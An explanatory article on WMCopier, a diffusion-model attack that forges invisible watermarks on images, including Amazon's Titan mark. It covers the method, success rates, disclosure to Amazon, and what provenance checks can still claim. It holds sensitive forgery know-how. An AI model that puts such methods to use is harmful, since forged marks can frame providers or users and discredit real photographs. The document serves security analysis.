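# WMCopier: forging invisible image watermarks with diffusion models

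## What does an invisible watermark show, and what does it mean to forge one?

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. Companies that run image generators add watermarks so that they, regulators and the public can recognise a picture as machine-made and trace it to the service it came from. Google uses a system called SynthID, and Amazon watermarks images from its Titan generator. In 2025, Ziping Dong and colleagues at Zhejiang University published WMCopier, an attack that forges these watermarks, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The attacker collects images that carry one provider's watermark, trains an image-generating model on them, and uses that model to put the same watermark on any other image. The attacker does not need a secret key, knowledge of the watermarking algorithm or access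 to the detector.

### Embedding, extraction and the threshold

*WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) divides watermarking into embedding, extraction and verification. An encoder embeds a message, which is a string of bits, in a clean image to produce a marked image that looks the same. In extraction, a detector computes a string of bits from an image. The provider then verifies the watermark by comparing those bits with the expected message and calculating the share that match, called the bit accuracy. The message usually identifies a model and contains no information about the individual picture. Stability AI, for instance, converts the text "StableDiffusionV1" into bits and embeds them.

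The detector computes a string of bits for any image, even an unmarked one, in which case about half the bits match the message by chance. A genuine mark often loses a few bits when someone compresses or resizes the image. The provider therefore has to choose a detection threshold, the bit accuracy at which it declares an image watermarked. This threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary unmarked images that the detector wrongly accepts.

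If a message has 32 bits and each bit the detector reads from an unmarked image is an independent fair coin toss, the chance of at least k matches is the number of ways to get k or more heads in 32 tosses, divided by 2^32. That chance is 5.5% for 21 matches and 2.5% for 22, so a provider that tolerates a 5% false positive rate sets the threshold at 22. A provider that tolerates one false positive in a million needs at least 30 matches, because an unmarked image reaches 29 or more by luck about 1.3 times in a million.

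| Tolerated false positive rate | Matching bits needed, of 32 | Bit accuracy | Actual rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 68.75% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 84.4% | about 1 in 17,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 93.75% | about 1 in 8.1 million |

Researchers use all of these levels. The May 2025 text of WMCopier uses a false positive rate of 5%, which for a 40-bit message means at least 26 bits must match. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives one in 10,000 as an example of an acceptable rate. *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking* (Dong, Li and Wang, 2026), a later study with the same first author as WMCopier, sets every threshold to keep the rate below one in a million.

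The choice of threshold can determine whether a forgery succeeds. When Dong and colleagues tried an older attack on a 32-bit scheme, the forged photographs matched 74% of the bits on average, or about 24 of 32, and the detector accepted 81% of the photographs at the 5% threshold. An image with 24 matches fails at both of the stricter settings in the table. But a stricter threshold can also reject genuine marks. In the same paper, adding noise to images lowered the bit accuracy of genuine marks from another 32-bit scheme to about 86%, or roughly 27 bits, so a provider that required 30 matches would miss many of its own pictures.

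The coin-toss model is an assumption. If a detector leans towards certain bits on real photographs, its error rate will differ from the calculated one, so it is worth checking the detector on a large set of unmarked images. Dong and colleagues use the heading "FPR" for the share of forged images that the detector accepts, because they count a forged image as an unmarked one wrongly accepted. "Forgery success rate" is a clearer name because it distinguishes this number from the false positive rate on ordinary images.

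### Forgery and removal

An attacker can try to cause either kind of error. A removal attack alters a marked image until the detector misses the mark, and a forgery alters an unmarked image until the detector accepts it. In both cases, the attacker wants the change to be too small to see. Cao and colleagues call resistance to removal "robustness" and count resistance to forgery under "security". A scheme can resist removal well but hardly resist forgery at all. For example, Dong, Li and Wang put images marked by a neural scheme called CIN through six distortions, including noise, blur and cropping, and still read back more than 99% of the bits on average. They also found that a detector can still read CIN's mark almost perfectly after someone extracts it from one set of images and adds it to another.

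Removing a watermark hurts people who rely on it to spot generated images, while forging one hurts the provider first. If someone puts a company's mark on an illegal or defamatory picture, the detector traces the picture to that company, whose reputation and legal standing suffer even though it had nothing to do with the picture. If the scheme embeds an identifier for each user, a customer could be blamed. A forged mark can also discredit a real photograph, because the detector will report it as machine-made.

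A positive result shows only that the pixels decode to something close to the provider's message. We can infer that the provider put the message there only as long as nobody else can do the same.

### Where the signal sits

Some schemes add the mark to a finished image. The classical method DWT-DCT splits the image into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, applies a cosine transform to selected bands and writes the bits into the resulting numbers. HiDDeN trains two neural networks together, one to hide a message and one to recover it. During training, it applies simulated distortions to the marked image before recovery so that the networks learn to handle them. RivaGAN also uses neural networks, with an attention mechanism that adapts the embedding to the image's content.

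Other schemes add the watermark while a diffusion model is generating the image. To train such a model, a developer mixes images with random noise, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to enough to hide the picture completely, and teaches a neural network to predict the noise in each mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this until an image is left. A sampling method called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) adds no new randomness during these steps, so the same starting noise always produces the same image.

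Because the path is fixed, a program can also follow it backwards. This process, called inversion, takes a finished image and computes the noisy version from which the model would rebuild it. The result is approximate because errors build up as the inversion goes deeper into the noise. These errors are worse for images unlike those the model trained on.

Stable Signature, from Meta AI, is built into the generator. Its developers retrain a diffusion model's decoder, the last part of the model, which turns an internal representation into pixels, so that every image carries a 48-bit signature. Semantic watermarks are added to the starting noise, so they shape the whole image. Tree-Ring writes a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of that noise. The pattern carries no message, and the detector estimates the starting noise from an image and checks it for the rings. Gaussian Shading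 encrypts a message and uses it to select noise values that still look like ordinary random noise.

### What earlier forgers needed

Researchers classify forgery attacks by what the attacker needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker has partial access to the system, such as pairs of clean and marked images or the ability to query the detector. In a no-box attack, the attacker has only marked images published by the provider or its users. Some writers instead use "graybox" when the attacker has pairs and "blackbox" when the attacker has none.

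Pairs of clean and watermarked images are useful to an attacker because subtracting the clean image from the marked one gives the residual, which is the exact change the encoder made. Dong and colleagues argue that real attackers will seldom get such pairs. A commercial generator embeds the watermark before it delivers the image, so the user never sees a clean copy, and providers rarely disclose which algorithm they use. The argument is weaker for detector access, since Amazon, for example, has offered a public detector.

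The oldest of these forgeries is also among the least demanding, since it needs neither the key nor the algorithm. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) filtered an image to estimate its watermark, adapted the estimate to a second image and inserted it there. They reported that the attack worked very well on both commercial and non-commercial schemes.

Two decades later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Watermark Faker*, described their work as the first attempt to forge image watermarks with generative learning. Their method needed much more than Kutter's did. They assumed access to pairs of clean and watermarked images, and used 12,288 photographs to train one network to turn a clean image into its watermarked version while a second tried to tell the forgeries from genuinely watermarked images. Several of the schemes they attacked hide the watermark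 in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where the changes are so small that an ordinary network can barely detect them. So they split each pixel value into its eight bits and fed these into the network separately.

An image can look almost identical to a genuine watermarked one without carrying the watermark. Wang and colleagues measured similarity by PSNR, a scale in decibels on which higher means closer, and Dong and colleagues treat anything above 30 as visually indistinguishable. Against the simplest scheme, a standard image-translation network produced pictures that scored 34 decibels when compared with the genuine marked ones, but the watermark extracted from them was noise, at 9 decibels. Wang's network produced slightly worse pictures, at 31 decibels, but the extracted watermark scored 37. It did less well against a scheme that works on frequencies, where the forged watermark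 scored about 10 decibels and the genuine one scored 17.

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, which appeared at NeurIPS under the title *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, dropped the need for pairs. Their estimate of the residual is

average of n marked images − average of n clean images.

The content differs from picture to picture and averages out, while the pattern common to all the marked images remains. The attacker then adds that pattern to any target image. The clean images need not match the marked ones, and in the unpaired experiments Yang and colleagues took them from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. They also forged Tree-Ring marks by averaging. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the detector classified none of the forgeries correctly, and when they averaged 500 images, the scores of forged and genuine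 pictures overlapped. The averaging also exposed a faint ripple in every Tree-Ring image, so they questioned how semantic such watermarks are.

Averaging works on some schemes and fails completely on others. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) found that averaging forges CIN and another neural scheme, MBRS, very well because their marks hardly depend on the picture. They also found that it fails on Video Seal, whose marks depend heavily on the picture. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) found that averaging failed every time against Gaussian Shading.

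The reference images are probably the smaller part of the weakness, although Dong and colleagues blame it on them because ImageNet photographs are never quite the clean counterparts of the marked ones. In their own test on everyday photographs, Yang's method reached 63% bit accuracy against HiDDeN and 51% against RivaGAN, where guessing would give 50%. The 2026 study by Dong, Li and Wang removed the problem of reference images by averaging 100 true residuals, and its scores correspond to about 64% for HiDDeN and 54% for RivaGAN. Perfect references would therefore have improved the averaging method very little on these two schemes. Their marks change with the image, so a forger has to learn how they change in order to copy them.

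### What WMCopier assumes

WMCopier is meant to learn this from marked images alone. The first version of the paper, *Imperceptible but Forgeable* (March 2025), called the attack DiffForge, and Cao and colleagues still list it under that name. It described the attack as the first to forge invisible watermarks in a no-box setting, which is hard to reconcile with Kutter's work in 2000. The May version, which uses the new name, describes it more narrowly as the first no-box forgery attack based on diffusion models.

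The attacker here cannot embed watermarks or use the detector, but has many watermarked images. Dong and colleagues used 5,000 per watermarking scheme in WMCopier's main experiments, while Müller's and Souček's attacks each need only one. An attacker could collect the images from sites where people share or sell generated images and prompts, such as PromptHero and PromptBase, or pay the service to generate them.

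They also assume that the provider doesn't change its watermarking scheme during the attack. In the basic form of the attack, every training image must also carry the same message. The list of the attacker's capabilities omits this condition, which appears only in the description of the training set, but Dong, Li and Wang mention it when they distinguish WMCopier from attacks that work with a handful of images. A provider that embeds one fixed identifier for each model, as Stability AI did, meets both conditions.

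## How does WMCopier copy a watermark without the key, and how often does it succeed?

WMCopier works in three stages. The attacker trains a diffusion model on the collected marked images, passes a clean image partway through that model so that the image picks up the mark, and then adjusts the pixels to strengthen the mark and undo unwanted changes. Researchers already knew that image generators and language models trained on watermarked data produce watermarked output, and Dong and colleagues cite examples of both. But a forger usually wants to mark a particular picture, not generate a new one, so WMCopier needs the second and third stages.

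### Estimation: training on marked images only

The model takes no text prompt. As usual, training mixes each image x with random noise ε, at some noise level t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, so the picture fades as the noise grows. Training minimizes the squared error of the network's prediction of ε.

A marked image is a clean image x plus a residual w. If we put x + w into the formula in place of x, the noisy marked image turns out to be the noisy clean image plus a faded copy of the mark:

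xₜ + √αₜ · w

The extra term shifts the network's noise prediction, written ε̂, by a small amount that Dong and colleagues call δₜ(w):

ε̂(xₜ + √αₜ · w) ≈ ε̂(xₜ) + δₜ(w)

They argue that this bias accumulates from one denoising step to the next and steers the output towards marked images.

Many different images could have produced a given noisy mixture, and a network trained on squared error learns to approximate their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Every image in the training set carries the watermark, so the average contains whatever the watermarks have in common for pictures of that kind. Each denoising step moves the picture a little closer to that average. The attacker never has to isolate the watermark or know what it looks like.

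### Injection: part of the way into the noise and back

To put the mark on a chosen picture, the attacker inverts the picture and then lets the model denoise it. One DDIM denoising step, from level t to the level below, is

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

The part in brackets removes the predicted noise, and dividing by √αₜ gives the model's current estimate of the clean image. The rest of the formula mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. Inversion applies the same rule in reverse, starting from the clean image and raising the noise level at each step.

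WMCopier runs only 40 of a possible 100 noising steps before it starts to denoise the image. Those steps cover the first 400 of the 1,000 noise levels used in training, and Dong and colleagues found that the watermark is lost, and comes back, within that range. A rough calculation shows why such a faint signal disappears early. If the mark changes pixels by about 1.5% of their range, then under a noise schedule that many diffusion models use, the noise is about 11 times as strong as the mark at level 100 and nearly 70 times at level 400. The main shapes in the picture are much stronger than the mark, so they are still there at level 400, when denoising starts.

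Deeper inversion strengthens the watermark only slightly and does much more damage to the image. Inversion errors accumulate, and near pure noise the model also has to rebuild the scene's layout from what it learned from a few thousand images. With all 100 steps, the forged image still has high bit accuracy, but its content is badly degraded. The first version of the paper, *Imperceptible but Forgeable*, chose the depth adaptively, while the later work uses 40 steps by default.

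At this stage, the same network does both the inverting and the denoising. If the steps were infinitely small, the two passes would cancel and return the original picture with no mark. With finite steps they don't cancel, because inversion has to use the noise prediction from one level to jump to the next. The mark must therefore come in through the mismatch between the two passes, which may be why injection works much better on some schemes than on others.

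### Refinement: strengthening the mark and repairing the picture

After injection, the attacker has a forged image xᶠ that may have a weak mark and some visible damage. The third stage changes its pixels in small steps:

new xᶠ = xᶠ + η · ∇[log p(xᶠ) − λ · ‖xᶠ − x‖²]

Here p is the probability distribution of marked images, ∇ is the direction in which the bracketed expression grows fastest, and η is the step size. The first term is larger the more an image looks like a typical marked image. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the original picture x, and λ sets its weight.

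Nobody can write down p, but the diffusion model supplies the gradient that the formula needs. The program adds a very small amount of noise to the forged image and runs the network on it:

∇ log p(xᶠ) ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − αₜ)

The predicted noise is the part of the image that doesn't fit the watermarked images the model trained on, so moving the pixels in the opposite direction makes the image fit them better.

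In the main experiments, λ is 100 and η is 0.0001. As the formula is written, the penalty then pulls each pixel 2% of the way back to its original value in every round. Over the 100 rounds that WMCopier uses, the penalty alone would undo about 87% of the changes made during injection. The other term keeps restoring the changes that marked images have in common, which renews the mark while unrelated damage fades. Refinement can therefore improve both the mark and the picture. Dong and colleagues found that more than 100 rounds brought little further gain, and that a larger λ gave a closer copy of the original but slightly lower bit accuracy.

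They also measured the forgeries with and without this stage. The May 2025 version of the paper gives these results, with forgery success at the threshold that tolerates 5% false positives:

| Scheme | Bit accuracy, without → with refinement | Forgery success | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 63.0% → 89.6% | 39% → 95% | 32.4 → 33.8 |
| HiDDeN | 80.6% → 99.4% | 92% → 100% | 29.8 → 32.8 |
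| RivaGAN | 89.9% → 95.9% | 95% → 97% | 31.9 → 34.0 |
| Stable Signature | 97.6% → 98.2% | 100% → 100% | 25.6 → 31.3 |

The main effect of refinement depends on the watermarking scheme. On DWT-DCT, it mainly strengthens the forged watermark. Injection alone gets only 13 percentage points above chance, and refinement adds another 27. On Stable Signature, injection copies the watermark almost completely but leaves image quality well below the paper's 30-decibel standard, so refinement mainly improves the image.

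Forgeries of HiDDeN and RivaGAN watermarks depend on refinement more than the success column suggests. Without it, a typical HiDDeN forgery matches about 24 of 30 bits and a typical RivaGAN forgery about 29 of 32. Both pass easily at the 5% threshold, but a provider that tolerates only one false positive in a million would require 28 and 30 matching bits, and would reject both.

### How often the forgeries passed

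The main test covers the same four schemes. For each one, Dong and colleagues trained a separate model on 5,000 marked images, then forged the mark on pictures from four public collections. MS-COCO and ImageNet contain ordinary photographs, CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits, and DiffusionDB contains images that people generated with Stable Diffusion. Dong's team also ran Wang's attack and Yang and colleagues' averaging method for comparison.

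The October 2025 version, which NeurIPS published, lowers the allowed false-positive rate from 5% to one in a million. The figures below for this stricter threshold come from a summary of the NeurIPS paper on the website Paper Notes, not from the paper itself.

| Attack | PSNR (decibels) | Bit accuracy | Success at 5% | Success at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMCopier | 32.9 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 83.7% |
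| Wang | 31.5 | 84.3% | 93.8% | 76.6% |
| Yang | 30.6 | 54.5% | 11.3% | 0.08% |

WMCopier beat Wang's attack, even though Wang's had access to pairs of clean and marked images. The gap in success rate is small at the 5% threshold because it is so lenient that a forgery with a third of its bits wrong can come close to passing. The two attacks differ more clearly in bit accuracy.

Average PSNR and bit accuracy are the same in both versions, so WMCopier's success rate fell from 97.4% to 83.7% because of the stricter threshold, not a weaker attack. The March version reported 96.4% for open-source schemes. Much of the drop probably comes from DWT-DCT, where forgeries match just under 90% of the bits on average but a 32-bit message needs 94% to pass. The stricter threshold hardly affects HiDDeN forgeries, which succeed 95.9% of the time in the same summary.

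Unlike WMCopier's own figures, the strict figure for Wang's attack is hard to reconcile with the attack's average bit accuracy. If the thresholds follow the coin-toss calculation, three of the four schemes require more than 93% of the bits to match. The average bit accuracy is only 84.3%, so 76.6% of the forgeries could pass only if nearly every accepted forgery matched exactly the minimum number of bits. Either the October version sets its thresholds in some other way or one of the numbers is wrong.

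With DWT-DCT, the detector accepted forged marks more often than genuine ones. The scheme often fails to read genuine marks. When Dong and colleagues used it to watermark the four collections, the marks averaged 84% bit accuracy, and the detector accepted 83% of the images at the 5% threshold. WMCopier's forgeries averaged 88% bit accuracy, and the detector accepted 90% of them.

The choice of training images probably explains this. Dong and colleagues assumed that a provider would release only images whose marks it could read reliably, so they trained the model on 5,000 images from which the detector recovered every bit. The model learned from the scheme's clearest marks and then put similar marks on pictures where the real encoder does badly. The assumption is reasonable for a provider that checks its images before release. Without that check, an attacker would have worse training data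 and might do less well.

### Why averaging fails on marks that WMCopier can forge

A single averaged pattern works only on schemes whose marks hardly change with the image. To measure how well a scheme's marks carry over to other images, Dong, Li and Wang devised a score called residual transferability. They embed the same message in 100 images, subtract the clean originals and average the residuals. They then add the average to 100 unrelated images, read the bits and repeat the process for five messages. If a is the average bit accuracy, then

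residual transferability = 2a − 1, or 0 if that is negative

A score of 0 means the detector does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it reads the transferred mark perfectly. The measure uses the true residuals, which an attacker would have to estimate, so it shows the best that plain averaging could do with any estimation method.

| Scheme | Residual transferability |
|---|---|
| CIN | 1.00 |
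| VINE | 0.99 |
| MBRS | 0.98 |
| HiDDeN | 0.28 |
| RivaGAN | 0.08 |

Using more images would not help with HiDDeN or RivaGAN, whose scores barely changed when Dong, Li and Wang averaged 1,000 residuals instead of 100. Yang and colleagues had already classified both schemes as "content-adaptive", meaning that the mark's placement and strength depend on the picture.

Dong, Li and Wang also looked for the cause by redesigning the networks and retraining them. When they replaced RivaGAN's attention mechanism with a fixed pattern, the score rose from about 0.07 to 0.95. HiDDeN's encoder copies the message to every position in the image and mixes it with the local features, and its decoder combines information from the whole image before averaging. Removing either of these design elements alone changed the score little, but removing both raised it from 0.21 to 0.985. None of the changes to the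 training data, message length or simulated distortions had an effect this large.

They then did the reverse, adding HiDDeN's design to MBRS. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.12, but the quality of the marked images also fell sharply, from 42 decibels to 27. These experiments are good evidence that the low scores come from the architecture. They also suggest that tying a mark to the image can reduce picture quality, at least in a scheme not built for it.

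WMCopier forged watermarks for both low-scoring schemes, reaching 99.4% bit accuracy on HiDDeN and 95.9% on RivaGAN. A single fixed pattern could not have done that, even one averaged from perfect residuals. WMCopier probably succeeds because its diffusion model learns how the watermark varies with the image. The model predicts noise from its input image, so it can change a patch of sky differently from a patch of grass, based on how such patches looked in the watermarked training images.

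This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it directly. Dong, Li and Wang did not run WMCopier. They also did not measure transferability for DWT-DCT or Stable Signature, so it is unclear whether WMCopier needed to adapt to the image on those schemes. A direct test would compare the change WMCopier makes to a picture with the residual the real encoder would add to the same picture.

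A forgery can pass even if the model changes the image differently from the encoder, because the detector only has to read the right bits, and more than one pattern of pixels can produce them. With DWT-DCT, the model's forgeries were easier to read than the encoder's own marks on the same collections, which suggests that the model does not simply reproduce what the encoder would have done. It may have learned which features the detector responds to in marked images without learning the rule the encoder uses to put them there.

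### What remains unexplained about the model

The May version reports that the models memorised part of their training data. When Dong and colleagues let them generate pictures freely, the results lacked variety, which they attribute to the small training set. Training used each of the 5,000 images about a thousand times, over 20,000 iterations with batches of 256. Memorisation would be a serious fault in an ordinary image generator, but it matters less here because shallow inversion takes the content from the target picture. The high scores on four quite different collections also show that the marks carried over to new images. Memorisation could still limit how well the model learns to adapt a mark to content that is rare in the training set.

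The equation for the noisy marked image holds for any residual, including one that changes with the picture, so it can't explain which properties of the mark the network learns or how many images it needs to learn them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically studied how to guide a diffusion model towards the watermark distribution. They used a standard training setup, changing only the image resolution from scheme to scheme, and in their NeurIPS slides they leave other architectures and training methods to future work. The success rates therefore come from an untuned model, and a forger who tuned the training for one scheme might do better.

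## What happened with Amazon's deployed watermark, and what can provenance checks still claim?

Dong and colleagues also tried WMCopier on Amazon's watermark, which is in commercial use. They chose it because anyone could submit an image to its detector, so they could test forgeries without knowing the watermarking algorithm.

They generated 5,000 images with Amazon's Titan model, using only ten prompts, and trained the diffusion model on them. They then forged the mark on 100 pictures from each of the four collections in their main test. Amazon's detector reports whether it found a watermark and how confident it is, and Dong's team recorded the confidence as a number up to 3. Dong and colleagues give these results in the May 2025 version of the paper:

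| Target pictures | WMCopier: accepted | Average confidence | PSNR (decibels) | Averaging: accepted | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 100% | 2.94 | 32.6 | 29% | 23.4 |
| MS-COCO | 100% | 2.97 | 32.9 | 32% | 24.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | 100% | 2.98 | 31.8 | 42% | 24.1 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 2.89 | 32.9 | 28% | 24.0 |

The detector accepted 399 of the 400 WMCopier forgeries and 131 of the 400 made with Yang's averaging method. The averaging forgeries also scored only 2 for confidence and were well below the 30-decibel standard for image quality. Dong's team also tried WMCopier on their own photographs and on pictures from the web. The detector attributed all of them to Titan, though the paper doesn't give the number of images tested.

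Amazon has not disclosed how it calculates confidence, and Dong and colleagues could only guess that it depends on bit accuracy. Accepting only the top score of 3 would have stopped the forgeries made by averaging but few of those made by WMCopier, because an average of 2.89 in a set of 100 pictures means at most 11 scored below 3.

The samples are small but large enough for the main finding. If the true success rate on a collection were 97%, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be about 5%. A more important limitation is that the test covers one provider at one time. The paper also doesn't report how often the detector accepted the same pictures before the forgery, but the detector rejected two-thirds of the averaging forgeries, so it wasn't accepting everything.

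The attack was also cheap. For a separate experiment with a larger training set, Dong and colleagues estimate that generating 20,000 images costs about $800. At that rate, the 5,000 images for the Amazon test would cost about $200, plus computing time. An attacker could pay less by collecting images that other people had posted.

### Two reports and two fixes

Amazon had already fixed a different forgery flaw in the same service. Wickens and Schulz (2024), in *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'*, described how they found it for the security company HiddenLayer. When a user asked Titan to edit a small part of a photograph, it watermarked the whole picture. The user then had nearly identical images with and without the watermark, a pair that Dong and colleagues say attackers seldom get. On September 13, 2024, Amazon changed the service to mark only the areas Titan had modified. That change would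 not stop WMCopier, which doesn't need such pairs.

Wickens and Schulz also noticed that the mark followed the edges of objects and that the detector could usually find it in pieces as small as 32 by 32 pixels. This may explain why images from only ten prompts were enough to train WMCopier. Even a few scenes contain many kinds of edges, so a model could learn a local pattern from them and apply it to other pictures. But neither study tested this explanation, and Amazon may have changed the mark between the two.

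Dong's team reported WMCopier to Amazon's Responsible AI team and worked with it on a solution. In a statement reproduced in the paper, Amazon said that an update released on March 28, 2025 "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and another image generator, Nova Canvas. It added that it had maintained its existing detection accuracy and that customers did not need to do anything.

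The statement doesn't mention forgery or explain what changed. Dong and colleagues write that Amazon has deployed the solution, but they report no forgery success rate against the updated service. The near-perfect rate is therefore good evidence that Amazon's deployed watermark could be forged in early 2025, but it doesn't show whether it still can be.

### Why the result does not carry over to SynthID

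Dong and colleagues did not test Google's SynthID because they had no access to its detector. Google has since opened it, and Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced on November 20, 2025, in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, that users of Google's chatbot could check images. On October 7, 2026, Google launched a website where anyone can upload an image or video. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools.

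In *SynthID-Image*, Google researchers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) name forgery and removal as an attacker's two main aims. They describe training the system so that a mark extracted from one image is unlikely to work on another. They also suggest that the provider store a compact numerical description of each image it generates, and accept a mark only if the image also matches one of those descriptions. They say they explored such combinations, but do not say that Google's public checker uses this one.

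Tying the mark to the image may not prevent forgery, since WMCopier forged HiDDeN's and RivaGAN's marks, which also vary with the picture. SynthID may still be harder to forge, since Google trained it specifically against transfer. Gowal and colleagues don't disclose whether all images from one product carry the same message, which the basic form of WMCopier requires. They tested image quality and how well the mark survives 30 common changes, such as cropping and compression, but not resistance to forgery.

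There is little outside evidence on forging deployed watermarks. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* reported that a software developer claimed to have inserted SynthID marks into other works, but Google denied it. *MarkNull* (2026) found that several attacks could defeat SynthID detection on a sample of 20 images, but it tested removal, not forgery. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* found that watermark hard to forge, but it is a separate system for text.

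If someone did find a practical way to forge the watermark, Google could not simply replace it. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can update its detector at any time, but images already released keep their old marks. The detector has to keep recognising those marks, so it may keep accepting forgeries of them. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

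More companies now depend on the same technology. On May 19, 2026, OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and previewed a public checker. It already attached Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company extended SynthID to audio in July and to text in the European Union in October.

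### How much a positive result is worth

Providers already warn people not to conclude much from a negative result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, explains that an image with no detectable signal may still have come from OpenAI, because its metadata may be gone or its watermark degraded. It may also have come from another company's model.

They are more confident about positive results. OpenAI tells ordinary users that if its checker finds either its watermark or trusted credentials, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools", and that errors are rare. In its developer guide, OpenAI more carefully advises treating a detected signal as evidence of that signal, not as a complete history of the file. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a SynthID mark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image.

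These statements are reasonable if false positives arise only by accident. Forgery adds a second source of error, which a simple ratio can show:

strength of a positive result = r / (f + q · s)

Here r is the share of the provider's own images that the detector accepts, and f is the false positive rate on other images. q is the share of those other images on which someone has tried to forge the mark, and s is the success rate of those attempts. The result is roughly how many times more often the detector accepts the provider's images than anyone else's.

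Suppose r is 99% and f is one in a million. Without forgery, the ratio is about a million. Now suppose attackers have tried to forge the mark on one in 10,000 outside images and succeed 84% of the time, roughly WMCopier's rate against academic schemes in the October 2025 version. The ratio falls to about 12,000. Forgeries could be much more common among images at the centre of a political or legal dispute, because attackers have more reason to target them. If attackers had tried to forge the mark on one in 20 of these images, the ratio would be about 24.

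The values of q are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why a very low false positive rate can mislead. If a provider reduced f from one in a million to one in a billion, the last two ratios would hardly change unless the stricter threshold also rejected forgeries.

### What signed metadata adds

Content Credentials follow an open standard called C2PA. Typically, the generator records where the image came from, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with public information. If someone changes the pixels or attaches the record to another image, the fingerprint no longer matches the file. Collecting thousands of signed images doesn't help a forger, because the signatures don't reveal the key.

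OpenAI's checker treats credentials as evidence that content came from OpenAI only if they are valid, name OpenAI as the issuer and record that AI generated the content. But credentials are easily lost, and OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, screenshots, resizing and file format changes among the causes. Sharing images often involves these steps, so a picture shared on social media may have only its watermark left.

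| What the checker finds | What this supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials, with or without a watermark | The named provider issued the file | Whether the caption or context is true |
| Watermark only | The provider's tool may have made or edited the image | Whether the metadata was lost or the mark is forged |
| Neither | Very little | Whether AI made the image at all |

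OpenAI presents the watermark as a backup for when metadata doesn't survive, but that is also when a forgery is hardest to recognise. A forger can leave out the credentials instead of imitating them, and the file will look like any other picture that people have copied and reposted.

### Three disputes a watermark cannot settle

If someone forges a provider's watermark on an abusive image and posts it without metadata, the provider can deny having made the image and point to the missing credentials. But its genuine images often lose their credentials too. A record of everything it has generated would be better evidence, if the provider keeps one and outsiders trust it. Even a genuine watermark with a fixed message doesn't show which customer was responsible for the image, and OpenAI warns developers not to infer an individual creator from its results.

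A forged mark can also make people dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated. Journalists and fact-checkers already rely on positive results from watermark checks. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used a SynthID mark to debunk a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) took a mark to show that a picture of the British home secretary came from OpenAI's tools. Neither case shows signs of forgery, and both conclusions may well be right, but a forged mark on a real photograph would support the same reasoning.

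Real photographs can also test positive without forgery. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that politicians had shared five images that Google's tool flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. When The Intercept (2026) checked a White House image with Gemini, the first response was that it carried signs of Google's AI, and a later response called the same image an authentic photograph. These reports concern the reliability of Google's checking tools and are not evidence that anyone forged a mark.

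A genuine watermark on a real photograph may only mean that someone edited it. Apple's iOS 27.2 adds SynthID to some photographs that people edit with AI (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*). A watermark therefore doesn't show that the event in the picture never happened. A photographer accused of faking a picture could respond with the original file, or with credentials that the camera signed when it took the picture, if the camera supports them.

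In the third dispute, the possibility of forgery can help a dishonest provider instead of harming an honest one. The provider's model produces a harmful image, the detector finds the mark, and the provider claims that someone forged it. Once researchers have shown that forgery is possible, the mark alone can't disprove that claim. If the file still has credentials with the provider's valid signature, the denial is much harder to believe, because a forger would have needed the secret key. Without those credentials, the best evidence may be the provider's own generation records, which it has a reason to withhold.

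### What the law asks for

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. OpenAI cited compliance with the Act as its reason for extending provenance signals to text in October 2026.

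This duty covers a provider's own output. The article doesn't explicitly require the provider to stop other people from copying its mark onto images it didn't generate. A regulator could argue that a mark anyone can forge is not "reliable", but robustness to editing and removal fits the wording more directly. Even if a provider marks every image it generates, it may still be unclear who put the mark on a particular image.

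## Which countermeasures stop this kind of forgery?

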